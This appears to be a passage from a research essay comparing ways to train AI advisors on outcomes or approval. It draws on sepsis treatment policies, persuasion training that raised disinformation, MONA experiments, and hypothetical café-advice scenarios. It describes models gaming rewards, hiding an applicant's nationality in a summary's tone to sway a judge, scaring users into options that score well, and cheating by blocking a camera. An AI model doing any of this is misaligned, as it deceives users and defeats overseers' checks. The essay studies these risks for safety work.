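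Framing a colleague does not help more programs pass their tests, so the misbehaviour in these experiments looks more like a general decline in conduct than an attempt to get a result. The experiments support the concern that training on a bad measure can spoil a model's character, but they are weak evidence that the model acquires goals beyond the task.

### A treatment advisor rewarded for survival

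The best-known example involving advice with real consequences is the AI Clinician, a medical system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, before the current chatbots. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the system sorts patients into 750 possible states and calculates which of 25 dose combinations reduces mortality most in each state.

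The AI Clinician learned from hospital records, with survival after 90 days as the reward. Critics asked why it did not use a quicker measure, such as whether the patient's blood pressure recovered. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied by citing evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can lead to worse survival later. They wrote that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. Much the same objection applies to rating advice on the spot.

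The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the best survival rates, according to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*. The doctors were not following the system, though, and patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the survival rates are not strong evidence that the recommendations were better.

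Several of the system's creators had already helped to write a warning about this, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). It reported that treatment policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of the sickest patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no similar patients who had gone untreated, so the algorithm's estimates favored an option doctors had rarely tried over treatments with known poor results.

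Noise makes this problem worse. According to a 2019 critique described in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimated values. Suppose that 60% of these patients survive on the usual treatment, and that doctors have tried ten rare treatments on four patients each, all with a true survival rate of 50%. Each rare treatment has a 5 in 16 chance of saving at least three of its four patients and so appearing better than the usual one. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 98%. An algorithm that chooses the treatment with the best record will then almost always choose an inferior one.

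Gottesman and colleagues also described an algorithm that could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator. It chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because that was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared. Someone who saw only the algorithm's behaviour might have mistaken the overuse for a preference for ventilation.

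### Testing a treatment policy on old records

Past records make it hard to test such an advisor as well as to train it. A standard method gives each patient's history a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors would give treatment $a_t$ to a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, $\pi_e$ is zero for every other one, so a patient counts only if doctors chose the policy's treatment at every step. The patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data had 13 decisions each on average. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or two or three of the 19,275 patients. The average outcome for so few patients is a poor estimate of how good the policy is.

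Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually beat the doctors by this kind of calculation. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation had counted only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that their own system could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to treatments that doctors used relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This safeguard is reasonable, but the evidence is thinner for the other states, nearly a third of the total. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and that they had never tested it on patients.

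The problem has come up again with OVISS, a later model for deciding when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. *ABC’S of AI* urges caution about the model because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than expected. Earlier trials of such drugs had found only low-certainty evidence of any reduction.

### When doctors improve on bad advice

A more recent system estimates the risk of death under each of twelve treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its choices were better than the doctors' overall. But its advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, when several of a patient's organ systems looked abnormal or when the viable treatments varied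 widely.

They then gave 228 critical care physicians complex cases to decide, with or without its help. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians working alone chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, often by choosing a treatment close to the one recommended. This was not a statistically significant improvement over working alone, but it was clearly much better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the recommendation.

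A developer who trained the system on results, rewarding it for how well physicians did after reading its advice, would be giving it credit for their corrections. In these cases, the advice would have looked right 56% of the time when it was right only 32% of the time. The developer might still want to reward advice that prompts doctors to think harder, since a few of the physicians said it had helped them in this way. But a model trained this way could learn to make provocative recommendations instead of correct ones, and less expert users might simply follow them.

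The sepsis advisors' mistakes don't show that training on survival gives a model a goal about the world. The AI Clinician's designers wrote the aim of reducing deaths into the calculation. The system only recommends a pair of doses for each of 750 states, so it has no way to pursue survival by other means. It also learned from records of patients whose doctors had never seen its advice, so training could not have rewarded it for frightening or persuading them. Training a chatbot on what happens after real conversations could reward those tactics.

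### Training models to win sales and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write persuasive sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to remain truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the message the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

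The next table gives the results of that second version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model.

| Job and model | Win rate against the original model | Fault measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
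| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that the largest of these increases was in disinformation, which rose 188.6%, from about 17 misleading posts to about 49 in a test set of 1,024 news articles. That increase is worrying on a platform with millions of posts, but most of the model's posts remained accurate. One pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. One post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

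Participants also compared sales pitches by the trained and original Llama models, and in 56.2% of cases they said the trained model's would make them more likely to buy. The training had taught the model something about persuading real readers as well as pleasing simulated ones.

But a "sale" in this experiment is a choice between two pitches that the customer has just read. He never receives the watch case, so he can't discover that it isn't silicone. The seller gets a result, but the customer's choice is closer to immediate approval. Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight would at least have given him a chance to complain. El and Zou's experiment is therefore better evidence about training on approval than about training on results. It is also a reason to check whose results a developer measures, because an advisor trained on a shop's sales learns from outcomes for the shop, not for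 the customer.

The experiment also provides little evidence of a goal. If the models had been lying to win, misconduct should have increased most where it helped most. But Qwen's sales pitches became somewhat more misleading while its win rate barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The training taught the models to imitate winning messages, including any invented details. A tendency to make vivid and specific claims would explain most of the results.

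### How to look for a goal about the world

There is good evidence that training on tests can teach a model to follow its grader, at least in coding, and mixed evidence that learning to cheat makes it behave badly elsewhere. None of these studies found a model with a lasting goal about the world outside its task, but they were also unlikely to find one. The coding experiments tested whose preferences a model followed, the AI Clinician could only recommend doses, and El and Zou's simulated customers never experienced the results of their purchases. Researchers have hardly tested whether advisors develop such goals, so the fear that they will remains mostly theoretical.

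To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on the first-year profits of the café owners it advises, and another on a careful overseer's approval. Both would then advise an owner who wants to close on Sundays to be with his children, though opening would earn him another $15,000 a year. A good advisor would mention the money and help him plan a six-day week. If only the profit-trained advisor keeps pressing him to open, training on profits has changed how it treats him.

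The advisor might only have picked up a habit of recommending longer hours, since longer hours usually raised profits in training. The developer could test this with another owner, who loses money on Sundays but likes to open for his regulars. An advisor with the habit would encourage him to stay open, while one that had profit as its goal would press him to close.

The advisor might also be pursuing its score. To test for this, the developer could borrow the method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learns from documents that the grader rewards profits and that the developer wants advisors to respect their clients' wishes. The other learns that the grader rewards respect for clients' wishes and that the developer wants profits. If the advisor wants a high score, only the first copy will press the owner. If it wants to do what the developer intends, only the second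 will. If it wants the owner to make money whatever anyone else prefers, both will.

Even then, the goal might not extend beyond giving advice. The developer could let the advisor send emails for the owner, which it was never able to do in training, and see whether it starts hiring Sunday staff without asking him. She could also tell it that he plans to retire in a year, and see whether it urges him to take on a ten-year expansion he doesn't want. An advisor that did both would be doing what people fear from training on results, which is using new means, over a longer period than its training covered, to bring about a result the owner had rejected.

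Some other goals could make the test misleading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. Such an advisor might press for profits because it expected developers to keep using profitable advisors, so the documents should also vary what it believes about how developers choose which models to keep. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no reward-seeking in a new model could simply mean that the method had failed. The developer would therefore need to run the same test on an advisor she had deliberately trained to want profits, to make sure the test could detect that goal.

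## Can feedback use results without rewarding the pursuit of them?

A developer might want the judge to learn from results without rewarding the advisor for pursuing them. Liang and colleagues think simulated hindsight achieves this, but Farquhar and colleagues think it brings back the problem that judging in advance was meant to solve.

They even disagree about the effect of a better simulator. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, because raters will get a truer picture of what advice leads to. Farquhar and colleagues say that if an AI acted inside a perfect simulator and earned approval for what happened there, its incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A flawed simulator would be slightly safer, because the AI would gain nothing from exploiting features of the world that the simulator leaves out.

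### What a simulation corrects

The advisor can't make the simulator's forecasts rosier, but it can still influence which option the user chooses, and so which forecast applies.

Suppose he can open the café, keep his job or buy the franchise. After seeing the simulated results, he would rate the café 2 out of 10, the job 6 and the franchise 8. The advisor can describe all three honestly, falsely promise that the café will thrive, or falsely warn him that he is about to lose his job. Suppose the promise makes him value the café at 9, and the warning makes him value the job at 3.

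| Reply | Opens café | Keeps job | Buys franchise | Rating on the spot | Rating after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account | 10% | 70% | 20% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| False promise about the café | 90% | 10% | 0% | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| False scare about the job | 0% | 10% | 90% | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The false promise scores 2.7 points higher than honesty on the spot but 3.6 points lower after the simulation, as Liang and colleagues would predict. The scare scores higher than honesty both times. The simulation corrects his beliefs only about the option he chose, and the scare was about an option he gave up, so even a perfect simulator would produce the same scores.

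A defender can reply that he really is better off with the franchise, which is true if his rating covers everything he cares about. Suppose it leaves out his weekends, and the franchise is really worth 5 to him. The scare then leaves him at 5.1 on average and the honest account at 5.4, but training still scores the scare at 7.8 and the honest account at 6.0. The advisor didn't cause the error in the rating, but training rewards it for steering people toward the options that ratings overstate most.

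The rater in this method also remembers the conversation, so he could mark the advisor down for pressuring him. But he would have to take off more than 1.8 points, and if his franchise is prospering, he may not realise that the advisor pressured him. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments could hardly reveal this problem, because the chatbot's job was to steer customers to the best-scoring product.

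### When the judge passes on a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues have some direct evidence for their side. In their loan task, a model summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. In one variant, they kept the short-sighted training but changed where the summary's approval came from. A frozen copy of the model decided from the summary, and the result of that decision became the approval. The frozen copy couldn't learn a code, but the summariser still learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, which changed the copy's decisions.

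A transcript from their loan experiments shows how slight the change in tone can be. A teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 wanted to borrow $5,000. The summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application described her as Welsh, but included a warning that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English.

The user in simulated hindsight is in much the same position as the frozen copy. He reads what the advisor wrote and makes a decision, and the advisor is scored on the result. The loan experiment is therefore a working example of the scare about the job, with a model in place of a person.

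Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves steps that would help her.
2. She predicts how useful a step will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next.
3. She relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator and uses the result.
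5. The AI finishes it in a simulator.
6. The AI finishes it in the real world, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. Simulated hindsight is closest to the fourth, except that the user takes the overseer's place.

Prediction markets are a borderline case. Farquhar and colleagues include them among the acceptable sources of approval, but describe how one could go wrong in the loan task. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

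The same thing could happen to an advisor trained one message at a time. Suppose an overseer would give a frightening opening question a 5 and a question about the rent a 6. Based on how such conversations usually go, a predictor forecasts final ratings of 7.8 for the frightening question and 6.0 for the rent question. If the overseer uses those forecasts as her marks, training favours the frightening question, as it would if credit were passed back from later messages.

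But accurate forecasts alone can't be the problem. To train a capable advisor in advance, an overseer has to be good at predicting what its advice will lead to. If accurate forecasts were dangerous in themselves, a wiser overseer would be more dangerous than a foolish one. The user is protected because she can see why the frightening question works and refuse to reward it. Farquhar and colleagues' objection therefore holds for a judge who rates the predicted outcome, but it is much weaker against one who uses forecasts to check the advisor's facts and then rates how it treated the user.

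### A small test of learned approval

Farquhar and colleagues left the question of how to construct approval for others to test. Heath (2026) began testing it in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the small grid in which an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole instead of one.

Heath first checked the original result using data that the MONA team had released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they don't come from a new full-scale run.

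Heath then built five kinds of approval. One was ideal, one had added noise and one was deliberately wrong. The other two came from a learned overseer, with and without an adjustment to make its probabilities more reliable. This overseer had two simple classifiers trained on examples from recorded games. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 60% and 10% would receive 0.5.

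No agent trained with learned approval went back to heavy cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed. Its average true return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 an agent would get by wandering for all 50 moves without scoring.

As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The pilot runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced either good behaviour or cheating. The classifiers also learned from examples labelled as cheating, so someone already knew what the cheating looked like, whereas MONA is supposed to help when nobody does.

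The experiment did not include approval based on simulated outcomes, which Heath left to future work, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Liang and colleagues. It does suggest that replacing ideal approval with a learned judge could have serious drawbacks, even in a game on a four-by-four board.

### When results can safely inform the judge

These arguments suggest three conditions for using results in feedback. First, the forecast has to be independent of the advisor, or the advisor can gain by making false promises. Second, no step can receive credit for another step's results, or the advisor can gain by setting up a later success. Third, the judge has to be able to follow how the advisor reached a result as well as see the result itself, or the advisor can gain by frightening people into choices that score well.

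The forecaster's training also has to be independent. If the forecaster trains on what happened after people read its forecasts, it may need counterfactual scoring, which treats each forecast as if nobody had read it.

The next table applies the conditions to four designs.

| Design | Is the forecast independent of the advisor? | Does credit stay within a step? | Can the judge follow the route? |
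|---|---|---|---|
| User rates the advice months later | No | No | Only as far as the user noticed it |
| User rates it after a simulation | Yes for each option, but the advice affects his choice | Only if each message has its own score, and the forecast can still carry later effects | Only as far as the user noticed it |
| Predictor breaks ties between approved options | Only if it ignores the advisor's influence on the user | Not if it forecasts the whole conversation | Yes, one option at a time |
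| Outcome statistics train the judge | Yes, if the records don't come from this advisor | Yes, if the judge rates each message for itself | Depends on what the judge learned |

#### Ratings months later

Asking the user months later is the riskiest of these designs, because by then the advisor may have changed what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

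In another example, Bob would rate being turned into a conspiracy theorist at −100, but once converted he would rate each further dose of conspiracy content at +100. Over three rounds, a system that converts him collects $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, which is more than it would get by leaving him alone. Liang and colleagues' formal argument avoids this problem by holding the user's preferences fixed, but real ratings collected after months would not hold them fixed.

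Judging everything by the user's original standards can reinforce bad ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many situations. Delayed ratings may therefore be more useful for detecting that an advisor has gone wrong than for training it.

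#### Simulated hindsight

A developer could keep the simulator but change how the overseer uses it. In the example above, she would see the forecasts for the café, the job and the franchise, whichever one the user chose. She would then mark each message on whether it described the options accurately and left him free to decide. The message that scared him would lose marks for its false claim about his job and gain nothing from the franchise's rating of 8. But she could no longer reward advice that works for reasons she doesn't understand, and being able to do that is much of the appeal of using results.

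#### A predictor that breaks ties

Ought's compromise design for a business advisor limits the harm any single choice can do, but small choices can add up over a long conversation. Suppose each of ten messages has two versions that the supervisor rates equally, and the predictor always picks the one that makes the user 5 percentage points more likely to buy the franchise. The user's chance of buying it rises from 20% to 70%, even though the supervisor approved every message.

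The developer could reduce this risk by using the predictor only for the final recommendation. She could also have the supervisor occasionally read whole conversations to see how ties had been resolved.

#### Outcome statistics for the judge

Training the judge on results looks like the most promising of the four designs, but much depends on which results it learns from. Records of how many cafés survive on similar streets would help it check the advisor's claims. But if it were trained on which messages came before a profit, it could learn to reward frightening questions, because some of those messages contained them.

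Models that grade steps of reasoning already have a version of this problem. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a common way of labelling a step reflects how likely attempts continuing from it are to succeed, not whether the step is logically valid. The paper proposes training the grading model on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct exactly when every step is correct. That makes sense for a proof, but applied to advice, it would treat a profitable franchise as evidence that every message leading to it was sound, and a café that failed through bad luck as evidence that at least one message was wrong.

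An advisor can also learn to please a judge of individual steps at the expense of its task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained to edit videos, with one reward for the finished edit and another for good working habits, such as visual inspection and reflection. When the habit reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward began falling after 30 training updates. The model was using up its budget on good habits, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% when only the outcome was rewarded. An advisor trained this way might ask many sensible questions about the lease without ever saying whether to sign it.

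The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight on habits to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the model then scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. On another type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 from training on outcomes alone. Judging the steps was therefore useful early in training. But the rest of the training then relies on the outcome reward, which is much safer for a video that a grader can inspect than for advice about someone's life.

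### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model to advise simulated users over several messages. The users should care about something that their ratings leave out, such as free weekends. Otherwise, steering them towards the best-rated option would be good advice. The researchers would first record what the users choose after reading a neutral fact sheet, then measure how far each advisor moves users away from those choices.

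The researchers would then vary the simulator's accuracy and whether credit flows back across messages. Some judges would rate the simulated outcome, some would use the forecasts only to check the advisor's claims, and some would get no forecasts. For each combination, the researchers would count false claims, measure steering and calculate how well off the users actually were. They would need several runs of each, long enough for the advisors to become competent. Otherwise they could mistake incompetence for safety, as happened in Heath's pilot.

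If Liang and colleagues are right, a more accurate simulator should reduce false claims and leave users better off, even when the judge rates the outcome. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, training with that judge should produce more harmful steering as the simulator improves, even when credit stays within each message. Both could happen at once, as in the invented figures above, with fewer false promises about the option people choose and more pressure to choose it. If harmful steering appeared only when credit crossed messages, developers could keep simulated hindsight and score each message separately. If it appeared either way, but not with judges who only checked claims, developers should stop using the simulated outcome as the score.
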